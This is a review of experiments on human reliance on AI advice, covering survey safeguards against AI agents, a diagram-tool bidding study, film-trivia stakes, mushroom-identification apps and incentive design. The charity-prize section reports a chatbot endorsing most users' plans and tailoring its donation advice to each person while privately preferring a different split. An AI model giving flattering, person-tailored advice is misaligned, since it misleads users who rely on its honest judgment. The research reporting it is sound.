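The simplest safeguard is to ask participants not to use AI and tell them why. Prolific cites research in which this reduced use from 10.9 to 7.1 percent. In the experiment by Xu and Malkin, suspected use fell from 8 percent to zero, but with 50 people in each group the drop could be due to chance. The request also deterred some agents. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts and never completed the version that asked for answers without AI. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7, and Google's Gemini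 refused both versions every time. Agents that finished usually admitted to being AI when asked, so it is also worth including that question.

Blocking copy and paste has had mixed results. Prolific reports that blocking it and showing the text as an image nearly halved AI use. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 percent of participants of using AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. They recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.

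Most of these methods were designed for written answers. Prolific states that its check for chatbot use works only on free-text questions, although its check for agents works on any type. Participants in a study like Bo and colleagues' only click an option or type a number, so there may be nothing to paste. Recording when people leave the page helps somewhat, but Xu and Malkin found that it missed many suspected users and flagged many people who were not suspected. Asking participants to write a reason for each answer would give the software some text to check, but it would also make them think harder about the advice, which changes the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

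Supervised sessions would be more secure, but any ban on outside help also removes a normal way of checking advice. Someone who doubts a chatbot at home can search the web or ask another chatbot. Participants who follow wrong advice under a ban might have caught the mistake if they had been allowed to check it.

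## Bidding for the use of an AI tool that draws diagrams

People often have to decide whether to use an AI tool before they see what it will produce. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this decision by having 577 Americans watch a tool draw diagrams and then bid money for the chance to use it. The researchers tested whether mistakes on simple diagrams put people off more than mistakes on complex ones.

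AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. This pattern is called the "jagged frontier", a name from a 2023 study in which management consultants did worse with AI on a task outside its competence. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as smooth if it is better or worse than people by the same margin at every task, and as jagged if the margin varies.

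To measure this, they express each of a model's scores as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, then calculate the spread of those numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles. With only two tasks, the spread is half the difference:

(1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.5

For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were 2.29 and 0.47, and the spread fell to 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks but improved more on the puzzles. Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method but not to show whether AI in general is becoming less jagged.

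### Ten diagrams with planted errors

In the first phase of the diagram experiment, each participant watched the tool make ten attempts. For each one, they saw a sketch of the diagram and a prompt from a hypothetical user, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. Then they saw the result. Five of the diagrams were straight chains of three to seven boxes. The other five had the same numbers of boxes but included a complication, such as a fork.

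The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. To make the pattern easier to notice, they ordered the diagrams roughly by complexity, starting with the simplest for some participants and the most complex for others. Everyone then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on eight diagrams: two easier, four of medium difficulty and two harder. They had to write their own prompts, and earned $0.50 whenever the tool produced the right diagram. They did not see these results until the end, so they could not learn more about the tool between bids.

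### Why an honest bid is best

The bidding followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which economists use to find out what something is worth to a person. For each diagram, it works as follows.

1. The participant states the highest price they would pay to use the tool.
2. The computer draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays that price (not the bid) and uses the tool.
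4. If the price is higher than the bid, the participant pays nothing and cannot use the tool.

Participants paid out of a fixed sum that was the same for everyone. Suppose a participant thinks the tool has a 60 percent chance of success. Using it is then worth 0.60 × $0.50 = $0.30 to them, if they ignore the effort of writing a prompt. The table shows their average gain or loss, in cents, from three possible bids.

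| Price drawn | Bid of 20 cents | Bid of 30 cents | Bid of 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| 25 cents | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| 35 cents | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 45 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the low bid, the participant misses a good purchase at 25 cents, and with the high bid, they make a bad one at 35 cents. Bidding the true value avoids both mistakes. The bid determines only whether the participant buys, not how much they pay, so bidding low doesn't get them a better price. This makes the rule incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best by acting on what they believe.

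But the rule punishes inaccurate bids only lightly. If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, a bid that misses the true value by d cents has an average cost of

d² / (2 × 50) cents

A bid that is 10 cents too high or too low therefore costs a participant 1 cent on average, so participants gain little from thinking carefully about their bids.

Some people also misunderstand the rule. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used it to measure how much people valued a card they could exchange for $2. It failed to recover that value because some participants had misunderstood the rule. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, ran a similar experiment online. Fewer than a third of the offers were within 10 percent of the card's value, and people made larger mistakes when the range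 of possible prices was wider.

No participant in the diagram experiment reported being confused, but people who misunderstand a rule may not realise it. Anthis and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so such mistakes should have been about equally common in each group, but the mistakes could still have hidden some of the differences between groups.

### Bids fell less than the success rate

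Participants who had seen more errors bid less. The table compares participants' average bids with what a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payoff, would bid if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had observed.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Risk-neutral bid | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
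| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

Bids differed significantly between one and three errors (p = .009) and between three and five (p = .028). Both tests were one-sided, which is reasonable because the researchers had recorded, before collecting the data, their prediction that errors would reduce bids. A two-sided test would put the p-value for the second difference just above the usual .05 threshold.

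Success in the second phase also depended on the participant's own prompt, so a bid that differed from the risk-neutral one was not necessarily a mistake. Someone who doubted that they could write a clear description of a forked diagram had good reason to bid less than $0.45, even after watching the tool succeed nine times out of ten. Participants may also have disliked risk or wanted some compensation for writing the prompt.

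Doubts about prompting can explain why the bids were low, but not why they varied so little. If participants had expected their own prompts to work 60 percent as often as the ones they had seen, average bids would have fallen from 27 to 21 to 15 cents as the number of errors rose. They fell by only 6 cents between one error and five. Participants probably brought opinions about AI that ten attempts were not enough to replace. Confusion about the rule would have a similar effect, since people who bid at random would average about 25 cents however many errors they had seen.

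### Failures that people expect and failures they can learn

Participants bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .161). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because they would make the tool seem less predictable.

The result is still informative because the data are incompatible with an effect of 5 cents, roughly the smallest the researchers designed the study to detect. Before rounding, the difference was a little over 1 cent, with a standard error of about the same size, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one of 3 cents.

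They also tested whether three errors on simple diagrams lowered bids at least as much as five errors on complex ones, allowing a margin of 5 cents, and the comparison passed. But going from three errors to five lowered bids by only about 2 cents, so it could have passed even if the difficulty of the diagrams made no difference.

Anthis and colleagues explain the lack of an effect by distinguishing "alignment" (how closely a tool's failures match what people expect) from "clarity" (how certain people are about where it fails). A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know this and use it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams were less expected than errors on complex ones, but both patterns were easy to notice. If people care mainly about clarity, they should bid about the same in both cases.

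Clarity is valuable because it lets people use a tool selectively. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long ones. If they can see which spans are long, they can use only the safe ones. Similarly, suppose the diagram tool fails half the time and each use costs 25 cents. Someone who knows only the failure rate will break even on average, while someone who knows which diagrams it can draw, whether simple or complex, will use it only for those and gain 25 cents each time.

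The average bids can't show whether participants learned the pattern. A participant who has seen five errors on simple diagrams might conclude that the tool always fails on those and always succeeds on complex ones. They might then bid nothing on the two easier diagrams, 25 cents on the four middling ones and 49 cents on the two harder ones, for an average of just under 25 cents. A participant who has seen five errors on complex diagrams could make the same bids in reverse, with the same average. Someone who ignored the pattern and bid 25 cents every time would have almost the same average too. Separate averages for easy and hard diagrams would distinguish these cases.

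People may not learn such patterns well. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which errors would be harder to predict because they occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect such errors to reduce reliance more than errors on simple diagrams did.

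### Why earlier studies found that easy errors did more damage

Anthis and colleagues based their prediction partly on the experiment with three classifiers of sentences about laptops and jackets. Each classifier mislabelled 8 of 30 sentences.

| Sentences on which the classifier erred | Labels that participants agreed with | Accuracy that participants estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 66% |
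| Difficult | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible | 86% | 78% |

The estimates rose with the share of labels that participants had accepted, which suggests that people penalised the errors they noticed. The third classifier was right on only 2 of the 10 impossible sentences, but participants agreed with 67 percent of its labels for them. Some told Papenmeier and colleagues that they had accepted the label whenever they were in doubt. Participants in the diagram experiment, by contrast, saw a summary of the tool's errors, so they were much less likely to miss errors on complex diagrams.

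Detection can't explain the results of Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, because they told participants whether each answer was right. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard mathematics problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, then revised their estimate. They lowered it more if ChatGPT had failed on a problem that people find easy. On average, about 9 percent of people got the easy problems wrong and 77 percent got the hard ones wrong. The fitted effect was 0.076 percentage points for each point of difficulty, so the difference between an easy failure and a hard one was

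0.076 × (77.0 − 9.1) = 5.2 percentage points

A change of 5.2 percentage points in the expected chance of success is worth 2.6 cents when the reward is 50 cents. An effect of that size is consistent with the bids and would have been hard for Anthis and colleagues to detect. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, although participants saw a single result in one and ten in the other.

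In the diagram experiment, difficulty also had some effect on questionnaire answers. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks, and their ratings changed less favourably if they had seen errors on simple diagrams (p = .036, one-sided). Their opinion of AI in general may have changed without much effect on what they would pay for this tool.

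In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors on simple diagrams, they bid 9 cents less than people who follow the subject more closely. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each condition had only about 96 people, divided into three groups by how closely they followed AI, yet the standard errors were about as small as those for the whole sample. This suggests that the analysis treated each person's eight bids as if they came from different people.

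Dreyfuss and Raux also found an effect on behaviour outside the laboratory. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, like answering the same question with advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of the second. The parents weren't told the chatbot's success rate and had no obvious pattern to learn, so they may have had to judge it by how strange its mistakes seemed.

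### No reward for drawing the diagram by hand

Anthis and colleagues treat the bids as a measure of reliance, but participants could not earn the 50 cents by drawing the diagram themselves. Even someone who could draw it perfectly would have good reason to bid 45 cents for a tool they expected to succeed 90 percent of the time, because they would earn nothing without it. The bids therefore measure how likely people think they are to succeed with the tool, not whether they would choose it over their own work.

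This matters for the comparison between simple and complex diagrams. Suppose a person could earn the reward by drawing any of the diagrams by hand, but would pay 5 cents to avoid drawing a simple one and 30 cents to avoid drawing a complex one. A tool that worked only on complex diagrams would be worth up to 30 cents per complex diagram to them, while one that worked only on simple diagrams would be worth up to 5 cents per simple diagram. They should prefer the tool that fails on simple diagrams. In the actual experiment, success was worth 50 cents on any diagram, so participants had no such reason to care which diagrams the tool got wrong.

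Participants lost the price they had paid whenever the tool failed, which could be 20 cents or more, compared with a penny for each wrong answer in the biography experiment. But they never had to decide whether to accept what the tool produced, so the experiment can't measure overreliance. At work, by contrast, someone who uses such a tool can usually see that a box is missing and try another prompt.

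Dreyfuss and Raux studied something closer to a choice between a person and an AI. They had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems to one or the other, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Participants saw whether each choice had succeeded, then chose a final policy. The AI solved 66 percent of both "blue" and "green" problems, while people solved 78 percent of the blue ones and 23 percent of the green ones. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI, which gave an average of 72 percent correct. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants chose this policy, compared with 73 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

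Even there, the alternative to the AI was another person's answer rather than the participant's own. Anthis and colleagues could adapt their experiment by paying the same 50 cents for a correct diagram drawn by hand. An honest bid would then measure how much better off a participant expected to be with the tool than without it.

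## Questions with and without money at stake

A wrong answer in the biography experiment cost participants a penny, and a failed drawing cost them whatever they had paid for the tool. Researchers can test whether sums this small make people treat errors as costly by giving the same task to some participants with money at stake and to others without it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this in three of their five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total.

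These experiments tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, because a task that requires an answer to every question can't show this.

### Six questions about films

All five experiments used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose these details because people seldom write about them online, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent an answer.

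The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model made by StepFun. In Study 1a, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10 percent of requests. In the later studies, they saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded for each question. Of the 18 recorded answers, 16 were wrong. The other two, a white uniform and a green turtle, were on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every suggestion would be right about 11 percent of the time.

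Everyone received a base payment of £0.30, which was the only payment in Studies 1a and 1b. In Studies 2, 3 and 4, about half of the participants also earned $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while answering "I don't know" did not change their pay. The researchers explained this rule once in Study 2 and repeated it with every question in Studies 3 and 4. Participants had to request the advice in the first four studies, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

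The deduction matters because it gives people a reason to abstain. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and the chance of being right is p, answering pays on average when

p × γ − (1 − p) × β > 0, or p > β / (γ + β)

If the bonus for a correct answer and the deduction for a wrong one are both 10 cents, participants should answer only when they are more than 50 percent sure. With a bonus and no deduction, they should always guess.

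### What the money changed

Access to the AI nearly eliminated abstaining even when no money was at stake. The share of questions people abstained on fell from 36 to 6 percent in Study 1a and from 44 to 3 percent in Study 1b. The table gives the results of the three studies with money at stake.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstained** | | | | |
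| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Stakes had little effect on abstaining in Study 2, possibly because participants forgot the rule or because rating their confidence after each question encouraged them to guess. In Study 3, with constant reminders of the rule and no confidence ratings, stakes clearly increased abstaining with and without AI. In Study 4, the increase was clear only with AI.

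Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would increase abstaining less when people had AI advice. They found no sign of this in any of the three studies and concluded that AI and stakes had largely independent effects. That conclusion depends on measuring the effect of stakes in percentage points rather than odds. In Study 3, stakes multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 1.5 without AI and by about 5 with it.

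Putting money at stake raised correctness in all three studies when AI advice was available, but only in Study 2 when it was not. One sentence in the paper reverses this result for Study 4, but the data are clear. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, though chance is unlikely to explain the gain with AI because it was consistent across the studies.

People also asked for less advice when money was at stake. Average requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. This explains only part of the gain in correctness. Suppose people in Study 3 were right 28 percent of the time on questions they answered alone and 11 percent when they asked the AI. The drop in requests would then raise correctness by

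(0.744 / 6) × (0.278 − 0.111) = 0.021

or about 2 percentage points, compared with an actual gain of 5.5. In Study 4, nobody could avoid the advice, yet correctness still doubled. Some participants may have looked up the answers, which the researchers did not record. But people without AI had the same reason to do so, and the money did not make them more accurate in Studies 3 and 4. Most of the gain therefore probably came from people rejecting suggestions they had seen.

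### Confident and losing money

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for those with AI. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

People with AI estimated that they had a 73.5 percent chance of being right. At that accuracy, answering would have earned them an average of 4.7 cents per question, so the payment rule gave them good reason to answer almost everything, as they did. But they had overestimated their accuracy, and they lost an average of 38 cents over the six questions, almost as much as the base payment of roughly 40 cents. People without AI lost about 7 cents, and someone who always abstained would have lost nothing.

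In this experiment, the ten cents at stake made the cost of an error substantial relative to participants' pay. However, participants had no sign that they were losing money, because they received no feedback after each question.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, along with an AI assistant that gave, at random, either right answers or confident wrong ones. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group had no bonus or feedback. Among participants who consulted the assistant, the money and feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 percent and the acceptance of right advice from 87.6 to 92.2 percent.

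These participants had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even with both, wrong advice remained harmful. Participants solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the assistant erred, compared with 64.2 percent of those they did without the assistant.

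Money alone has not always helped. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), 28 people with raised stakes performed no better than 24 with low stakes, and they overrelied more on the AI. The groups were small, so the result needs replication. The fact-checking bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity* is more informative. On sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters working alone from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. But raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than the raters working alone. The bonus seems to have improved people's own research without making them more critical of the AI's research.

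### Advice that is almost never useful

Participants in the film experiments had good reason to want help, since they got only about 30 percent of the questions right by themselves. But following the AI would have lowered their accuracy to 11 percent, so the only benefit it could offer was an answer that took no effort.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice bad. When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may be making good use of it, but when its advice is bad, the same change can't be an efficient way to get correct answers.

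The best policy in this experiment was to ignore the AI completely, so the results can't distinguish people who judged each suggestion carefully from people who distrusted all of them. Fewer requests for advice count as an improvement here, but with an accurate AI they could be underreliance. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by making the AI correct about half the time.

Participants may also have reasonably trusted the advice because of their experience with better chatbots. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstaining falls as much when the advice is usually correct.

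They also argue that the AI led people to abandon answers they knew or could have worked out, because people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Part of the drop may have a less troubling explanation, which is that some answers were easy to guess. Acceptable answers included "a car" for Monica's vehicle, "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle and "a cat" for a character's pet. Someone who had seen none of the films could guess "a car" and "green" and get a third of the questions right, slightly more than the average person without AI. AI suggestions such as a Fiat 500 or a yellow turtle may therefore have replaced lucky guesses as well as knowledge.

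### When points become losses

Prospect theory suggests that a deduction might also make people more careful than a bonus of the same size. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) tested how describing pay as a loss affects people's work with an AI helper in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*. They analysed data from 397 of the 400 people they recruited.

Participants turned two on-screen dials, each with 24 settings, to find the best of 576 combinations. The scores formed a hidden landscape with one or four peaks, and participants could learn a combination's score only by trying it. They searched two landscapes alone and then two with a helper that controlled the right-hand dial, but they did not know how the helper worked. At each turn, it compared its previous setting with a new one and sometimes kept the worse one, especially early in the search.

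Every participant received $2 plus a bonus of up to $2. The gain group had positive scores and tried to collect points, while the loss group had negative scores and tried to lose as few points as possible.

With the helper available, people in the gain group tried about 6 fewer settings over the two landscapes and scored about as well as before. People in the loss group tried about 20 fewer, and their scores, adjusted for differences between landscapes, fell by roughly 5 percent. Gurney and colleagues suggest that some participants, especially in the loss group, trusted the helper too much.

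The researchers inferred this faith in the AI from reduced effort and did not measure it directly. People in the loss group had tried more settings when working alone, so they had more room to cut back. Because the helper examined two combinations at every turn, trying fewer settings did not necessarily mean searching less of the landscape. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, since effort fell significantly only when the helper arrived. The lower scores in the loss group are the best evidence that its members left too much to the AI.

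The result suggests that the threat of a loss doesn't necessarily make people check an AI more carefully. In this experiment, it seems to have made participants work harder alone and then hand over more of the work. However, the helper gave no recommendations that they could accept or reject, so the task can't measure overreliance in the usual sense.

### Dividing a £97 prize

An experimenter can offer one large prize instead of paying everyone a few cents. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a lottery for £97 and asked participants how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers.

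Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. But average donations did not differ significantly: they were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. This is another case in which trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do.

The chatbot may still have had an influence. The difference of £4.60 between AI advice and no advice has a 95 percent interval from about £1 in the opposite direction to £10, so the effect could be considerable. People who received advice had also stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them less willing to change it.

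The advice gave participants little reason to change their plans. The chatbot endorsed the participant's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When either kind of adviser suggested an amount, it averaged about £36. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. The model seems to have adapted its suggestions to the person it was talking to.

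No division of the prize between the participant and the charity is correct, so following the advice can't be counted as an error. The experiment can therefore measure the advice's influence but not overreliance on it. The stakes were also smaller than they looked. If one of the roughly 420 participants won the prize, moving £10 to the charity reduced a participant's expected winnings by only about 2.4 pence.

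### How researchers decide what to pay

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, of which 83 reported a base payment, including 47 that also reported a bonus. Eight did not mention pay. Researchers usually did not explain either kind of payment, although a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate for base payments. In 36 papers, researchers said they used incentives for a particular purpose, usually to make the task more like a real decision. Only five papers discussed how the researchers explained the payment to participants. In one of these studies, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a bonus, then gave it to everyone.

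Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage. They should then set a fair base payment, using a pilot study to estimate the time and effort required, and design a bonus that suits the purpose. Afterwards, they should ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivating, and consider how it may have affected the results. The review includes a template for reporting these choices.

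They applied this procedure to a trip-planning experiment that had paid £0.20 for each correct answer. They considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, but decided against it because the experimenters wanted to observe how much people relied on the AI, and the extra payment would have encouraged the behaviour they were measuring. Holstein and colleagues paid a bonus for answering independently, which distorted behaviour in a similar way.

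The review does not say how large a bonus should be. A rough minimum follows from the value of a participant's time. If careful judgment takes t hours per question, the participant values an hour at w, and the extra thought raises the chance of a correct answer by Δ, then it pays only if

γ + β ≥ w × t / Δ

Someone who values their time at $12 an hour and needs 30 seconds to judge a piece of advice spends $0.10 worth of time on each question. In the invented example from the beginning, choosing perfectly when to follow the AI raised accuracy by 0.165 compared with always following it. For judging the advice to be worth the time, the reward and the deduction would have to add up to at least $0.10 / 0.165, or 61 cents per question. Few of the experiments described so far offer stakes close to that.

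### What each payment scheme rewards

| Payment scheme | What pays best | Cost of following a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Finishing quickly | Nothing |
| Bonus for each correct answer | Answering everything, and checking when the likely gain is worth the effort | The missed bonus |
| Bonus and deduction | The same, but abstaining when too unsure, if the task allows it | The missed bonus plus the deduction |
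| Bonus above a threshold | Reaching the threshold | The whole bonus if the error takes the score below the threshold, otherwise nothing |
| Lottery entry for each correct answer | The same as a bonus for each correct answer | A small chance of missing a large prize |

The details of a payment rule can create unintended incentives. *Human-AI Complementarity* doubled the hourly pay of raters who completed at least six ratings with 80 percent accuracy. A rater who is right 70 percent of the time has a 42 percent chance of reaching that level over six ratings but only a 19 percent chance over 25, so the rule rewarded such raters for doing less work.

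If participants can't abstain, a deduction for wrong answers works much like a larger bonus for correct ones. Kaur and colleagues mention a study that paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. A participant who cares only about average earnings would have the same incentive to be careful if the bonus were 7 cents and there were no deduction. The deduction has a further effect only if participants can abstain or are particularly averse to losses.

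Deductions also raise an ethical problem, because participants have already given their time. In the film experiments, six wrong answers would cost a participant 60 cents, more than the base payment. Kaur and colleagues treat fair pay as an obligation and discourage punitive penalties and excessively large bonuses, because both can pressure participants.

Marcoccia and colleagues could have kept the same incentives without charging anyone by paying 20 cents for a correct answer, 10 cents for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Participants would still do best to answer only when more than 50 percent sure. But they would no longer experience a mistake as a loss, which may matter if the experiment is about fear of losing something. Giving them 60 cents at the start and deducting from that would preserve the loss and protect their base payment, although people may be less careful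 with money they have just received. Under either scheme, the worst outcome is receiving no bonus, so experimenters who want participants to fear anything worse have to use a story or deception.

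## Poisonous mushrooms and a fire alarm: staged danger

Experimenters can't expose participants to real danger, so to study reliance in dangerous situations they must either ask people to imagine the danger or trick them into believing in it. A team in Austria took the first approach with an app for identifying wild mushrooms. Engineers in the United States took the second by having a robot lead people to a meeting room and then filling the hallway outside with smoke.

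### Four requirements and three sources of risk

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) sets out what a study needs to measure trust in a machine. Participants must do a task with a measurable outcome and face a risk they know about, so that trusting or distrusting wrongly has some negative consequence. To measure trust through behaviour and not just questionnaires, the experimenter must let them choose whether to rely on the machine.

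Finally, experimenters studying explanations and similar aids must vary how trustworthy the machine is, because a good explanation should lower people's trust in a bad system. If an explanation raises trust in a system of unknown quality, nobody can tell whether it helped.

Miller describes three ways to create risk in a laboratory. Researchers can pay bonuses, turn the task into a game, or deceive participants into thinking they are in danger. Games create risk because people dislike losing points. In one of Miller's experiments, participants set up a leaderboard themselves, and people began asking to repeat the task without pay to climb it. Miller considers deception powerful but ethically problematic. Bonuses and points create only small risks, and Miller warns against using results from them to conclude that people would trust a system when the stakes are high.

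Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, used Miller's criteria to assess 46 user studies and found some element of risk in 36 of them (78.3 percent). Participants won or lost points in 21 studies and could earn a performance bonus in 10. Only one study used a task that was physically risky in itself, dismantling electric vehicle batteries for recycling. The studies without risk either assumed that participants would treat a simulated drive as real or didn't discuss risk. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that people in those studies demonstrated any trust.

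The 78.3 percent figure depends on counting points as a risk. If the categories don't overlap, only 15 of the 46 studies, about a third, put anything other than points at stake.

### Mushroom hunting with an app

People clearly need help identifying mushrooms, because many edible species have poisonous lookalikes that only an experienced picker can tell apart. The parasol mushroom is delicious when fried, but about 30 grams of the similar death cap can kill a person. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the Austrian team's account of its project, also notes that mushroom hunting is popular in Austria and Germany and that mushroom identification apps already exist. Participants could therefore easily imagine the situation.

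In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) ran the first study online with 410 people, who imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew. Each mushroom photograph came with output from a fictitious app called Forestly, which listed the most likely species with their probabilities, showed which were edible, and gave an overall edibility score. Participants then judged whether the mushroom was edible and decided whether to pick it. The researchers asked for both answers because people might be more cautious about picking a mushroom than about judging it edible.

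The predictions came from a real image classifier, but the researchers chose which ones to show. They looked through hundreds of photographs to find a mix of right and wrong predictions, familiar and unfamiliar species, and "edible" and "poisonous" verdicts. As in the biography experiment, they controlled how often participants saw the AI's genuine mistakes.

Half of the participants saw two kinds of explanation with each prediction. A heatmap marked the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier, and example photographs showed the mushrooms that were most similar by the classifier's measure. Half of the participants, chosen separately, read a short introduction to how the AI worked. The explanations improved people's decisions and made their trust more appropriate, but the introduction had no detectable effect.

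People who knew more about mushrooms did no better either, which is odd because the task was chosen for requiring expertise. The app may have provided most of the knowledge they needed, since it stated which species were poisonous and participants only had to judge whether it had named the right one. The knowledge test, which the researchers wrote with mycologists, may also have covered facts that are little help in identifying a mushroom from a photograph.

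All four groups saw the app's predictions, so the study didn't measure how accurate people were without the app and can't show how much it helped. As with the yes-or-no questions about meals, people could also match the app's wrong verdicts by guessing.

### An indoor forest and a third study

The team then moved the task to Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, analysed data from 328 of the 466 visitors who came. They excluded people who had played together, such as parents with children, and some visitors ran out of time.

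Visitors walked on wood chips among potted ferns and large branches, with recorded birdsong and the smell of fir trees around them. They searched for ten model mushrooms and scanned each one with a tablet, which showed a photograph and Forestly's verdict. According to the LIT Robopsychology Lab's *AI Forest* page, the aim was to make a goulash with as many different mushrooms as possible and no inedible ones. Visitors learned their results after the tenth mushroom.

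Explanations again improved both judgments of edibility and decisions about picking, even in this very different setting. But this time they had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the app.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested which kind of explanation had helped. In an online version of the game with 501 people, it compared heatmaps, similar photographs, and a new method that linked the heatmap to mushroom-related concepts.

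| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online hunt | 410 | Explanations, introduction to the AI | Explanations helped, the introduction did not |
| Festival forest | 328 | Explanations | Explanations helped |
| Online comparison | 501 | Type of explanation | Similar photographs helped most |

Similar photographs probably worked best because people could check them by eye. In the meal experiments, example plates had helped people catch errors for much the same reason. Festival visitors had also said they mostly looked at the photographs and found the heatmaps hard to understand.

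Explanations helped more with some mushrooms than with others. They were particularly effective when they looked suspicious and the AI's prediction was wrong, or when they looked reassuring and the prediction was right. For example, a heatmap that highlights only the background is a good reason to doubt the AI, but it could mislead people if the prediction is right.

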